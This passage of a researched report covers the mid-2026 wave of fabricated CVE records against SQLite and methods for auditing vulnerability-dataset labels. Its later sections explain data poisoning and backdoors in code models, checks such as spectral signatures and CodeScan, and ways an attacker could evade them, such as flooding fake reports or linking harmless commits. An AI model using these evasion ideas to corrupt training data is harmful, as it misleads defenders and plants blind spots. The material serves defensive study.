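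The first known objection came the next day. Nair (2026) passed another record from the batch to the maintainers of Fedora, a Linux distribution, in the ticket *CVE-2026-51296 sqlite*. One maintainer, Petr Khartskhaev, closed the ticket at 13:12 UTC on 28 July. He called this record and CVE-2026-51298 "completely bogus" and gave six reasons, including that he could not reproduce the flaw.

CVE-2026-51302, another record in the batch, received its first severity score 77 minutes after his finding, and Red Hat gave it a higher score that night. On the morning of 29 July the Dutch centre issued a public warning, NCSC-NL's *Kwetsbaarheid verholpen in SQLite door SQLite Consortium* (2026). It stated that SQLite's developers had released updates and had fixed the flaw in version 3.41, the same version that the CVE record called vulnerable.

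That afternoon Richard Hipp, SQLite's lead developer, posted a complaint titled *Fake CVEs against SQLite* on the project's forum (Hipp, 2026). He wrote that security analysts had been emailing him about "many dozen" fictitious records, and that a random sample had turned up no valid ones. The security company JFrog published its own tests in a post dated 30 July.

MITRE rejected CVE-2026-51302 on 31 July. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51304* (2026) shows that MITRE rejected a related record at 14:34 UTC that day because further investigation "showed that it was not a security issue". In *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list the same day that MITRE seemed to have rejected the whole batch, which also covered an image library and an audio library. The Dutch centre, NCSC-NL, withdrew its warning on Monday, 3 August, and explained that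 a language model had very probably hallucinated the flaw.

### Who set each score

MITRE's record had no severity score. CISA appears to have added a score of 9.8 on 28 July, because the change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) shows that score being added together with a rating in the scheme CISA uses for urgency. Red Hat gave a score of 10.0 along with its own "Critical" rating. The only known source for the later reduction to 7.6 is Berger's JFrog post, *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (2026).

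| Score for CVE-2026-51302 | Set by | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | MITRE | 27 July |
| 9.8 | CISA | 28 July |
| 10.0 | Red Hat | 29 July |
| 7.6 | Red Hat | 30 July |

The 9.8 and 10.0 scores differ only in "scope", which records whether an attack can affect more than the vulnerable program. Press coverage such as *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) emphasised the 10.0.

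The NVD probably only displayed CISA's scores for the records, though Berger writes that the NVD flagged the records as critical and that CISA agreed. On 27 July, NVD's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026) stated that the NVD had not yet made an assessment, and no NVD score is known. ThreatCluster's *AI-Generated Fake CVEs Mislead SQLite Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), an automated news summary, also attributes the scores to CISA.

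The NVD seems to have added a product identifier to the false record. The identifier, for SQLite 3.41.0, appeared in the Dutch log on the evening of 29 July, about six hours after Hipp's complaint. MITRE had named no product and CISA no longer compiled product lists, so an NVD analyst is the most likely source. The identifier made the record more harmful because scanners could now match it to installed software.

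### What JFrog tested

Berger examined six of the records, all of which described use-after-free flaws. The test had four steps:

1. Download SQLite's official source code, select the versions named in the advisories (3.41.0, 3.51.2 and 3.51.3), and compare the code with the claims.
2. Build those versions in isolated containers, so that nothing else on the machine could affect the result.
3. Run each advisory's example SQL statements, unchanged, with AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports invalid uses of memory.
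4. Compare the product and version details in the NVD and in GitHub's advisory database with the advisories.

According to the advisory for CVE-2026-51302, a function called `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg` freed memory that a second function, `exprComputeOperands`, went on using. But SQLite's developers added `exprComputeOperands` only in mid-2025, so version 3.41.0 does not contain it. `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg` doesn't free memory either. SQLite numbers the temporary slots it uses while working through a query, and this function puts a slot's number back on a list for reuse. The memory stays allocated. When Berger ran the example, the query finished normally.

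The other five claims failed in similar ways. The scores in the table are those in Berger's post.

| Record | Score | Problem in the claim | Result of the supplied example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | Cites lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with 2,706 lines | Stopped at invalid JSON |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | Names a function that 3.41.0 does not have | Stopped at invalid JSON |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | Cites a comment and an unrelated memory allocation | Ran normally |
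| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | Names a function added in 2025 | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | Describes a repair in 3.51.3 to a file that did not change | Stopped at invalid SQL |
| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | Gets a function's arguments wrong; SQLite clears the pointer at once | Ran normally |

The source code is stronger evidence than the failed examples, because three of the six were malformed. SQLite rejected those three before reaching the code in question, so they would have failed whether or not the flaw existed.

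When an advisory cites a function or line that is missing from the code, the flaw may still be real but reported against the wrong version. curl's first advisory, for example, described a real flaw but listed wrong versions. Khartskhaev checked this for CVE-2026-51296 and found that the cited line numbers fit the newest SQLite code, from version 3.53.4, so the advisory's writer had probably worked from a recent file. But that code was sound as well, because the function returns immediately each time it frees the memory.

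JFrog also reviewed all 55 advisories in the repository and judged 54 of them completely fabricated. The other described a real bug, but with unverified details. Berger gives evidence for only six of these verdicts. JFrog's review offers no published evidence for the rest, though Hipp's sample and MITRE's rejection support them.

The origin of the advisories is less certain. Berger combined them into one file and ran it through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. GPTZero classified the file as AI-generated. This is weak evidence, because such programs make mistakes and a result for the combined file does not show that a model wrote every advisory in it. A researcher might also use a language model to write up a real flaw. Plausible function names with wrong details do look like a model's errors, but the claims would be just as false if a person had invented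 them.

Nobody has established the motive. Whoever submitted the records may have wanted a list of CVE numbers for a job application, or to test whether MITRE would notice. Or they may have trusted a model's output without checking it, in which case the records were honest mistakes, not manipulation.

### Why the records passed

MITRE assigns CVE numbers for software whose makers are not CNAs, such as SQLite. According to Coopersmith, MITRE and most other CNAs that handle other people's code trust whoever requests a number to have verified the claim, because they often lack the money, software or information to check it themselves. Berger adds that MITRE's public form doesn't properly verify identity, and that no later step requires anyone to reproduce the flaw.

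Hipp says MITRE never contacted SQLite's developers. Another participant in the forum thread argued that the CNA rules required it to, since MITRE was acting as an ordinary CNA and was responsible for the record's accuracy. Hipp wrote that MITRE takes reports from anybody, "but boy do they require validation to get one taken down!" He says that MITRE ignored SQLite's developers and that the records came down because of pressure from others.

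The problem is older than language models. In a 2020 thread on the same forum, *When will/were recent "sqlite3 new security issues CVEs" be addressed?*, one participant complained about an "unresolveable" record for an error that the developers had fixed before any release.

Berger partly blames the NVD's backlog, describing its analysts as a safety net that broke in February 2024. This overstates their earlier role, because they did not routinely run code. Errors also got through when the NVD was fully staffed, as its many wrong version lists from before 2018 show.

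CISA, Red Hat and the Dutch centre all relied on the same description, so their agreement was little more evidence than a single verdict, as when antivirus engines copy one another. CISA's rating recorded that a "proof of concept" existed, meaning example code that triggers the flaw, but the example code triggered nothing. Red Hat's data listed 21 affected products and packages, although MITRE's record named none, and the Dutch warning cited Red Hat's page.

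SQLite could take control of its records by becoming a CNA, as curl did. When someone suggested this, Hipp replied that he already had enough process in his life.

### Whether a language model would notice

A model that searches vulnerability databases might catch a false record before acting on it. *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT with 100 real CVE numbers and 100 that a script had invented. ChatGPT first wrote an advisory for each number, and one evaluator judged the advisory believable for 96 of the real numbers and 97 of the fake ones. ChatGPT usually invented the text even for real numbers, since 95 of those 100 advisories bore no resemblance to the originals.

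Abdullah and colleagues then asked ChatGPT whether each of the 100 invented numbers was real or fake, and it identified none as fake. If it could recognise 3% of such numbers, it would have had about a 5% chance of missing all 100. The study doesn't report asking about real numbers, so ChatGPT may have called everything real. The result also provides little evidence about newer models or models that can search the CVE list, where an invented number returns nothing.

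Searching the list would not have exposed the SQLite records as fabricated, because they were on it under genuine numbers. A model would have had to compare their claims with the source code. Some models can apparently do this. Hipp reports that the Linux company SUSE ran many of the records through Claude, Anthropic's language model, which concluded that they were fabricated. But SUSE's result is public only through Hipp's post, which does not give the number of records or the instructions Claude received. A proper test would also include reports of real flaws, because a model that called every report fabricated would have done almost perfectly on this batch.

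### From a false record to a missed flaw

The immediate effect of the false records was false alarms, including the Dutch warning. Red Hat's data wrongly listed products as affected, and its *CVE-2026-51303 sqlite* (2026) shows five further tickets that depended on a single false record. Staff at several organisations spent time checking the claims, but nobody seems to have published a count of the alerts or the hours.

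Some copies of the records remained wrong after the rejection. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51300* now describes that record as fictitious and Red Hat's products as unaffected. But OSV's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), last modified on 1 August, presents the flaw as real in SQLite 3.41.0 and gives it a score of 7.5 from an unnamed source. OpenCVE marks CVE-2026-51302 as rejected but still displays Red Hat's score of 10.0. A tool that looks up SQLite 3.41.0 could therefore get a different answer from each database.

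Developers or AI agents could plausibly waste time repairing flaws that don't exist, but no case is documented. Berger warns that an AI agent might try to patch a nonexistent function and change sound code instead. Such changes can do damage. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a test by 1Password's researchers in which two language models wrote patches for six recent, complex vulnerabilities. More than half the patches failed to fix the flaw, added a new one, or both. Those vulnerabilities were real, so the test doesn't show what a model would do with an invented one.

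A false record can make a detector miss real flaws only indirectly, for example through wrong training labels. The SQLite records were unlikely to enter most datasets of vulnerable code, because neither link in CVE-2026-51302 led to a fixing commit. If a dataset builder had labelled the functions named in the description, the sound function `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg` would have been marked vulnerable, a kind of error that mostly causes false alarms. A more careful forger could link to a real but harmless commit. A builder using the standard method would then label the rest of the changed file "safe", including any undiscovered flaws. There is no evidence that any of the July records reached a training set.

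Fabricated reports can also use up the time people have for checking real ones. Suppose a team can examine 40 reports a week, most severe first, and receives 40 real ones. If ten fabricated reports rated "Critical" arrive as well, ten real ones have to wait. No such case is known among the SQLite records, but something similar happened with reports sent directly to Apple, rather than CVE records. According to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported because Apple's bug bounty*, which relays the Financial Times, Apple limited how many reports a researcher could submit because AI-generated ones had flooded its reviewers. Because of that limit, the Italian company Bynario could not report a serious flaw in macOS, though Apple later got in touch.

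People may also stop believing true reports. Hipp advised readers who saw new CVE records against SQLite that "you can probably assume they are fake". That assumption would have been correct for all but one of JFrog's 55 advisories, which described a real bug. If MITRE rejected that bug's record along with the others, as Coopersmith's "whole lot" suggests, the bug may have lost its CVE number, but Berger doesn't say which bug it was. The advice is riskier when applied to SQLite reports in general. Voss, a blogger, describes a rush of AI-assisted bug reports after version 3.53.0 came out in April 2026, and writes that the later release 3.53.4 consisted mostly of fixes for bugs that AI had found. These reports were about real defects, though not all of them were security flaws.

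The distrust is documented, but no flaw is known to have gone unfixed because of it. It could also create a blind spot in software. Suppose a company trains a model to sort true reports from false ones, using rejected records as the false examples. If the model cannot distinguish the 54 fabricated advisories from the real one, the formula from the section on poisoning gives the next similar report a 1 in 55 chance of being true, or 1.8%, and the model will classify it as false. Genuine SQLite reports in the training data would raise that figure. An attacker could lower it by submitting more fabricated reports about the kind of flaw they wanted the model to miss.

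## Checking labels and records for errors

Khartskhaev and Berger found the problems in the SQLite records by comparing the records with the source code, and Berger also ran the supplied examples. That is practical for a few records, but Big-Vul has 188,636 functions, too many to examine by hand. A team therefore needs checks that take little effort to find suspicious labels, and more laborious ones to settle the doubtful cases. The choice of checks matters because errors that cover a whole class of weakness are often harder to find than the same number of scattered errors.

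### Running the code

A tester can confirm a "vulnerable" label by finding an input that makes the old version of the code fail but not the repaired one, as agents do in CyberGym. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) checked nearly 36,000 labels from three datasets by running the code and attacking it. It confirmed 57% of them, corrected 19%, and left 22% undecided. The other 1.5% gave no usable measurement.

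One in four of the labels that received a verdict was wrong. In a blinded review of 581 sampled decisions, reviewers agreed with 90–92% of the confirmations and 93–99% of the corrections. Zhang and Chen also scored five existing detectors against the corrected labels without retraining them. All five had lower F1 scores on both Big-Vul and DiverseVul, so part of their original scores came from reproducing wrong labels.

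No number of failed attacks can show that code is safe, so this check leaves some labels undecided and can't confirm any "safe" label. A team that kept only the confirmed labels would probably lose many of the flaws that don't cause a crash, such as missing permission checks.

Testing by hand is slow. Dong and colleagues needed three researchers and four months to test 185 versions of seven programs. Zhang and Chen have released their method in reusable form, which should reduce the work for code that a team can build and run.

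### Comparing sources

Comparing records takes much less work. A program can look up one CVE number in the NVD, the CNA's record and the vendor's advisory, and list every difference in versions, weakness type or severity. This finds corrections that reached only some copies, as in the curl case. But it doesn't show which source is right, and it misses any error that one source copied from another.

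Researchers can use the code to determine which versions a vulnerability affects. Croft and colleagues considered the NVD's version lists too unreliable for their Firefox study, so they searched each older release for the lines that a fix later deleted or changed. They counted a file as vulnerable only if it contained all of those lines. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes several automated methods, including B-SZZ, which traces such lines back to the commit they came from.

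Neither method can trace a flaw if the fix only added lines, so both could have a blind spot for missing protections such as permission checks. Language models can also consider what a commit was for, but *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* warns that they cost substantially more to run.

### Duplicates and pairs

To find duplicates, Ding and colleagues removed all spaces and line breaks from each function and computed a hash, a short code that is the same for identical texts. Hashing takes little computing time, but it misses copies that differ only in spacing or line breaks unless these are removed first. DiverseVul's builders compared hashes without removing them, and 3.3% of the dataset's vulnerable test functions still had a copy in the training set.

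Hashes also reveal some wrong labels. If a function has the same hash before and after a fix, the fix changed only its formatting and can't have repaired a flaw there. Ding and colleagues discarded such functions, and also found unchanged functions in Big-Vul that appeared under both labels. A team should examine these contradictions before deleting anything, because a program that keeps the first copy may keep the wrong label. Hashing misses near-copies, since renaming one variable changes the hash, and it can't find an error that appears in every copy.

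Paired tests check the detector more than the data. Each test has four possible results, and the failures are more informative than the pass rate. The table shows the results for StarCoder2, which Ding and colleagues trained and tested on each of two datasets.

| Dataset | Both versions judged correctly | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Both judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 35.2% | 42.0% | 20.6% | 2.2% |
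| PrimeVul | 2.3% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 1.2% |

Most failures on Big-Vul were false alarms on repaired code, while on PrimeVul the model missed the flaw in nearly nine out of ten pairs. Only missed flaws point to a blind spot, so a team should report them separately for each weakness type.

A paired test takes almost no extra work once the repaired code is available, but errors in the dataset's labels also affect its results. If a developer changed a harmless function to match a repair elsewhere, both versions are safe, and a detector that correctly calls both safe fails the pair. PrimeVul's first labelling rule was right for 86% of the functions in a sample, so a perfect detector would pass only about 86% of the pairs labelled by that rule.

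The paired test also leaves out some flaws. Ding and colleagues required the vulnerable and repaired versions of a function to share at least 80% of their text, and could pair 5,480 of PrimeVul's 6,968 vulnerable functions this way. The remaining 21% include functions that developers repaired by deleting or largely rewriting them.

### How many examples to check

Suppose a share e of the labels in some group is wrong, and a reviewer checks n of them at random. The chance of finding at least one error is

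1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% gives the number of examples to check:

| Share of wrong labels in the group | Examples needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers apply to each class separately. A reviewer who draws 59 examples from the whole dataset may get only one or two from a rare class. The numbers are also correct only if the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who overlooks 30% of errors needs 85 examples instead of 59 to detect an error rate of 5%.

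A random check of a whole dataset can easily miss errors concentrated in one class of vulnerability. If 100 of the 200,000 functions labelled "safe" are vulnerable, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 39% chance of including even one of them. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 5,900. If all 100 are SQL injection flaws, a keyword search might narrow the "safe" code to 2,000 functions that build database queries. The error rate in that group is 5%, so sampling by class gives the same 95% chance with only 59 functions, about a hundredth as many.

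An audit must also check for vulnerable functions labelled "safe". Most audits in the earlier sections examined functions labelled "vulnerable", so they found many false labels but could not find this kind of error. To measure how common it is in a class, a team can collect known flaws of that class from another source, such as a vendor's bug tracker, and look up their labels in the dataset. If 50% of the class's vulnerable functions are labelled "safe", the level at which an ideal classifier stops flagging a clear-cut class, checking five known flaws will probably reveal the problem.

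Planning a sample by weakness type may not be enough either. Croft and colleagues found that Firefox's hidden flaws were distributed differently from the reported ones, with a higher share in the folders for media and for communication between processes. The difference was far larger than chance would produce. A sample drawn in proportion to the reported flaws would have given those folders too little weight.

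If their labels are right, the same 59 examples can also be used to measure the detector's recall for the class. If recall is about 80%, the estimate would be accurate to within roughly ten percentage points. The examples need to be independent, so several functions from one commit should count as one example. Covering 25 classes would take 1,475 examples, which is a lot of work but much less than relabelling a dataset.

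### Relabelling by people and by language models

Expert relabelling can be very accurate. In the check by Ding and colleagues, 94% of the "vulnerable" labels in SVEN, a manually labelled dataset, were correct. People also helped label Devign, but only 24% of its labels passed the same check. SVEN's builders had checked individual functions, not just whole commits. However, SVEN has only 803 vulnerable functions and covers nine weakness types.

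Experts also disagree about labels. The two people who labelled the Firefox data reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 and settled their differences by discussion. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. Ding and colleagues used three reviewers and a majority vote, and a senior expert led a discussion whenever anyone was unsure. Using three reviewers reduces individual mistakes but triples the work, and it doesn't remove mistakes that all the reviewers share, such as trusting a false description.

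Language models can relabel far more code. *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025) cites an earlier study in which filtering Big-Vul with a language model raised detectors' accuracy by 7–9%, but calls the method too expensive. *Labelling Bug-Fixing Commits with Local Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) studies models that run on a team's own computers, which should reduce the cost and the need to send code elsewhere. These models read the commit directly, so a missing or wrong link in a bug tracker does not affect the label.

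Newer models also seem much better at recognising flaws. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) gave several models 150 pieces of vulnerable code that they had disguised to evade GPT-4. GPT-4 identified the flaw in 12% of them and GPT-5 mini in 95%. GPT-5 mini reached 98% when the prompt named the suspected flaw.

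However, every piece of code in that test was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% when the prompt named the flaw. The test did not measure false alarms, and a team needs to know how common those are before it lets a model change labels. Including repaired versions of the same code would make it possible to measure them.

### Confident learning

Confident learning flags labels to which a model assigns a low probability. A common version divides the dataset into four parts, trains a model on three and uses it to predict the labels of the fourth. It repeats this for each part, so that every example has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. The method then averages the predicted probability of being vulnerable over all the functions labelled "vulnerable". It counts the "safe" functions that score above this average, and flags that number of the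 least plausible "safe" labels.

The method works well on some image collections. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.967 to 0.998 on several versions of a collection of small photographs, meaning that the method nearly always ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a correct one. It required four extra training runs of about six minutes each. But when about 20% of the labels were wrong, one in four of the labels it flagged was correct.

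It can also badly underestimate the number of errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) applied it to scanned documents with eleven models, which estimated that between 2% and 6% of the labels were wrong. A review of all 40,000 test pages found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8%.

It did much worse on real security data. When Croft and colleagues tried it on Firefox, only 4.1% of the files it flagged contained a known hidden flaw, and it found 11.3% of those flaws. An average release had about 83 such flaws, so a reviewer would have had to read roughly 230 files to find nine of them. This was still about five times better than picking files at random, but using the method to clean the training data lowered the detector's recall from 58% to 53%.

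Part of the reason is probably that confident learning can find scattered errors but misses the concentrated ones that create a blind spot. Suppose a share r of the vulnerable functions in one class is labelled "safe", and the model can't tell these from the correctly labelled ones. It then gives each of them a probability of about 1 − r of being vulnerable. If the average probability for functions labelled "vulnerable" is 0.7, the method flags the wrong labels only when r is below 0.3. Above that level it misses them, and when r is close to 1, the few correct labels are the ones that get a low probability.

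### Looking for deliberate poison

Two common checks for poisoning start with the list of numbers that a model trained on the suspect data computes internally for each example.

- Spectral signatures: the check subtracts the average from every list and finds the direction in which the examples differ most. It gives each example a score for how far it lies along that direction, and treats the highest scorers as poisoned. Versions for source code use several directions.
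- Activation clustering: the check compresses the lists to fewer numbers and sorts the examples into two groups, on the assumption that poisoned and clean examples activate different parts of the model.

Both checks work best when the poisoned examples share a trigger, because the model then treats them as a distinct group. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested them without a trigger. As in the study by Cotroneo and colleagues, the attacker replaced secure Python code with insecure code and left the task descriptions unchanged. The attacker poisoned between 5% and 20% of about 1,200 training examples.

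Spectral signatures achieved a best F1 of 0.34 and activation clustering 0.40, both with 20% of the data poisoned. Flagging every example would have scored 0.33. On clean data, spectral signatures flagged 10% of the examples for all three models, which suggests that the method always flags a fixed share. Activation clustering flagged between 1% and 61% of the clean data, depending on the model and settings.

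Semgrep, a static analyser that searches code for known insecure patterns, did better. With 5% of the data poisoned, it found 35 of the 60 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. With 20% poisoned, its recall stayed near 60%, but its F1 rose from 0.40 to 0.70, mostly because there was more poison to find. Semgrep needs no trained model, but it can't find patterns it has no rule for. Improta also tested code generators, where the insecure code itself is the poison. To check a detector's training data, a team would instead look for code that the analyser flags but the dataset labels "safe".

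A team can also train a classifier to recognise poisoned code. Ghannoum and Ghafari tested theirs on four attacks, leaving each out of the training data in turn. Accuracy stayed above 92% for three but fell from 90% to 61% for the fourth, which gives variables unusual names. Such a filter is useful against attacks that resemble known ones, but a team can't know in advance whether the next attack will be similar.

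### Scanning a finished model

Yan and colleagues' CodeScan checks a code generator without access to its training data. The defender can only send the model prompts and read its answers, and must name the weakness types to look for. For each type, the defender supplies 20 harmless, unfinished pieces of code that the model should complete securely.

CodeScan adds one candidate word or symbol to the end of all 20 prompts and collects the completions. It compares their structure line by line, ignoring details such as variable names. If many completions share a structure, GPT-5 mini checks whether that structure contains the weakness. If it does, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned. Otherwise, it tries the next candidate. The method relies on the fact that a poisoned model tends to complete the attacker's code once it has the first word, even without the trigger.

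Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models, mostly with seven billion parameters. For the poisoned models, the attackers had poisoned 1–5% of the training data, with or without a trigger. The main results cover 84 poisoned and 27 clean models and three weakness types. The paper reports a recall of 100% for CodeScan, but the precision figures imply that it flagged three of the poisoned models because of the wrong code. The paper counts a detection only if the method finds the right code, so CodeScan detected 81 of the 84, or 96%. An older method, BAIT, recovered the right code in only 43% of these models, even when the researchers gave it the first word.

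The scans wrongly flagged two of 27 clean models, a false-alarm rate of 7.4%. With so few models, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. Judging by the figures, Yan and colleagues scanned each clean model for only one weakness type. If the rate held and the errors were independent, separate scans for 25 types would raise at least one false alarm on 85% of clean models. Each scan took just under an hour on average.

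CodeScan does not work on a detector that outputs only "vulnerable" or "safe", because such a detector generates no code to compare. The nearest equivalent is to measure the detector's recall for each named class, though that can miss a backdoor.

### Why a poisoned model is a poor judge of its own labels

The checks that look inside a model have a basic weakness, which is that training has adapted the model to the suspect labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) measures how much this matters. In its setup, an attacker can change 3% of the labels on 50,000 small photographs but can't alter the photographs themselves. The changed labels plant a backdoor, so that the model classifies dogs as cats, for example, when the picture contains a faint wave pattern. The defender has no labels known to be correct.

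One check compares each picture's label with the labels of the 20 pictures most similar to it. When Dey and Islam measured similarity using the poisoned model's internal representations, the check's AUC on the dog-to-cat attack was 0.546, little better than guessing. The AUC rose to 0.967 when they used DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. It reached 0.995 with a model of the same design trained on clean labels, so the poisoned model's design did not cause the low score.

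Their most effective check against an attacker who doesn't expect it uses DINOv2 to compute an average for each class, then flags pictures that are closer to another class's average than to their own. The table shows how many correctly labelled pictures each method had to delete to catch at least 90% of the changed labels. SPECTRE is a refined version of spectral signatures.

| Method | Trucks to deer | Dogs to cats |
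|---|---|---|
| Class averages, using DINOv2 | 69 (0.1%) | 2,082 (4.3%) |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 (18%) | Did not reach 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 (18%) | 23,617 (49%) |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 (23%) | Did not reach 90% |

Dey and Islam then retrained the model on the data left after applying a cut-off that a real defender could set. The truck attack's success fell from 99.7% to 0.2%, and the dog attack's from 94.7% to 24.3%. The process, including retraining, took 1.08 times as long as one ordinary training run, compared with 2 times for SPECTRE, which first needs a poisoned model to examine.

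A good detection score did not always lead to a safer model. On the dog attack, confident learning had a slightly higher AUC than class averages (0.959 and 0.951), but after deletion the attack still worked 67% of the time with confident learning and 26% with class averages. AUC measures the whole ranking, while a defender deletes only the top of it. When an attacker knew about the class-average check and worked around it, the check found only 1.4% of the changed labels, while the cruder comparison with neighbours still found 58.5%.

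All of these results come from one collection of everyday photographs, and DINOv2 had trained on similar pictures. The closest experiment on code had much weaker results. Croft and colleagues cleaned Firefox data with a method that also relies on class averages, computed with CodeBERT, which had not trained on the suspect labels either. The method found 56% of the known hidden flaws, but 97% of the files it flagged had no known flaw. Similar classes are harder to separate, as dogs and cats are compared with trucks and deer, and a vulnerable file may differ from a sound one by a single line.

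### When every source has the same fault

Most of these checks look for disagreement, so they can miss an error that is repeated throughout the data. Suppose a reference database wrongly treats one kind of flaw as harmless, and the builders of both the training set and the test set copied their labels from it. All copies of a function then have the same wrong label. The labels are consistent across the four parts used in confident learning, and the detector's predictions match the test set. Recall by class doesn't reveal the error either, because no example of that class is labeled vulnerable in the test set, so the class is missing from the results.

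Checking records against a second database catches fewer errors when one database copies from the other. If two databases each get 10% of their records wrong, independently, both are wrong on 1%. If the second instead copies 90% of its records from the first, both are wrong on 9.1%. CISA, Red Hat and the Dutch centre agreed on the SQLite records because of this kind of copying.

Human review may not be an independent check either. PrimeVul's second labelling rule relies on NVD descriptions, which Ding and colleagues consider reliable because experts have analysed the records. But the NVD usually republishes descriptions written by others, and nobody had verified the SQLite ones. The reviewers who judged this rule 92% accurate also read the NVD descriptions, along with the code, commit messages and developers' discussions. A false description that named a function that wasn't vulnerable could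 therefore satisfy the rule and influence the reviewers who checked it.

When sources that share a record disagree, a team needs evidence from outside that record. A working attack is the strongest evidence, and the project's history can show whether the code existed in the version named. The maintainers can often explain why a suspicious line is safe. If they haven't reported a flaw, that proves little, because many projects fix flaws without announcing them. Croft and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 65% of vulnerability fixes are silent.

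A team can also check an old dataset's labels by looking up which of its "safe" functions later turned out to be vulnerable. This evidence is independent of the original labels because the dataset's builders could not have used it, though the list of such functions is never complete.

Where no outside source exists, a team can make its own test cases by removing a known protection from sound code, such as the check that a user has permission to edit a file. The team then knows the right label without using a database. Croft and colleagues found no wrong labels in Juliet's artificial programs. High recall on artificial flaws is weak evidence that a detector works, because they may be easier to find than real ones, but a detector that misses all of them very probably has a blind spot.

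### An order for a limited budget

A team that can't afford every check could work in this order:

1. Remove duplicates and examine contradictory copies. This takes little time, and removing copies from the D2A test set cut LineVul's recall from 63% to 5%.
2. Count the examples of each weakness type and compare the list with an outside one, such as MITRE's 25 most dangerous. Guo and Bettaieb found no cross-site request forgery in any of the 18 datasets whose types they could identify.
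3. Collect at least ten independently confirmed flaws for each important class, and 59 where possible, then report recall for each class. Group the results by project too, because LineVul trained on Big-Vul flagged 76 of 100 Chromium vulnerabilities and none of the 100 from Linux.
4. Add the repaired version of each flaw and count the four results of the paired test. Without this step, a detector that flags everything looks perfect, as LineVul trained on Devign did when it flagged 100% of the vulnerable functions.
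5. For any class with low recall, look up the confirmed flaws in the training data, then search the "safe" code for more. Semgrep found about 60% of the insecure code in Improta's experiment without needing a trained model.
6. Run the code, or ask the maintainers, where the sources disagree or where everything depends on a single record. Zhang and Chen's tests overturned a quarter of the labels on which they could reach a verdict.
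7. Use confident learning on what remains if scattered errors are still a concern, and have a person review each flag, since 96% of the files it flagged in Firefox had no known flaw.
8. Check for hidden triggers if outsiders could have altered the data. Spectral signatures and activation clustering come last because, without a trigger, their best results were little better than flagging everything.

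## Tracing where data came from, and new rules for record keepers

A team that finds a false record also has to find every label that came from it. That is only practical if the dataset has provenance, a checkable history of where each item came from and who changed it. Provenance can also expose some kinds of tampering, but it can't show that a record was true. A record's accuracy depends on the organisations that publish the records, and they began to change their rules in 2025 and 2026.

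### What provenance can prove

The hashes that reveal duplicates can also reveal changes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. Changing one label produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. If a dataset's builders publish the code, anyone who downloads the file can recompute it and check that the two match. A single hash for the whole file shows only that something has changed, but separate hashes for each function and its label would show where. For Big-Vul's 188,636 functions, those hashes would take up about six megabytes.

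An attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and its hash. To guard against this, the publisher can add a digital signature by signing the hash with a secret key, and users can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, the attacker can't produce a valid signature for an altered file. But users need to know the right public key and refuse unsigned copies. A signature also doesn't protect against tampering by the publisher or by someone who has stolen the key.

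A public change history makes it harder for a publisher to alter old entries unnoticed. The CVE Program keeps its list in a public Git repository. Git, which most programmers use to track changes to code, gives each saved version a hash that depends on the version before it. If somebody rewrote an old version, its hash and all later ones would change, and anyone with an earlier copy could tell. If CNNVD had kept its records this way, the 267 backdated entries would have shown up as edits. But the CVE history doesn't show who requested the numbers for the false SQLite records, only that MITRE published them.

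A dataset inventory lists the sources, their versions or download dates, and the rules for assigning labels. Another team can use the inventory and a saved copy of the sources to rebuild the labels. Any difference from the original labels is either a mistake or tampering, even if it happened before the builders signed the file. The download date matters because the NVD keeps changing its entries, as it did with the curl flaw.

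| Kind of tampering | Hash | Signature | Public change history | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger republishes a dataset with altered labels | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it if someone rebuilds the labels |
| A catalogue's operators quietly change old dates | Only if someone kept the old hash | No | Exposes it | No |
| A dataset builder alters labels before release | No | No | No | Exposes it if someone rebuilds the labels |
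| Someone submits a false record and the catalogue accepts it | No | No | No | No |

The last row describes the SQLite records, which MITRE published through its normal system, so a signature on each would have been valid. Provenance could still have helped people judge the records, because a claim by SQLite's own developers deserves more trust than one from an unknown GitHub account.

### Standards for software and datasets

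Several standards already cover parts of tracing where data came from. Most began as a way to protect software from attackers who might replace a program on its way from its author to its users.

- **in-toto** records a process step by step. The project's owner lists the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of its inputs and outputs, so the output of one step must match the input of the next. For a dataset, the steps might be downloading the records, fetching the fixes, extracting the functions and assigning labels. This exposes a file swapped between steps, but not a dishonest labeller.
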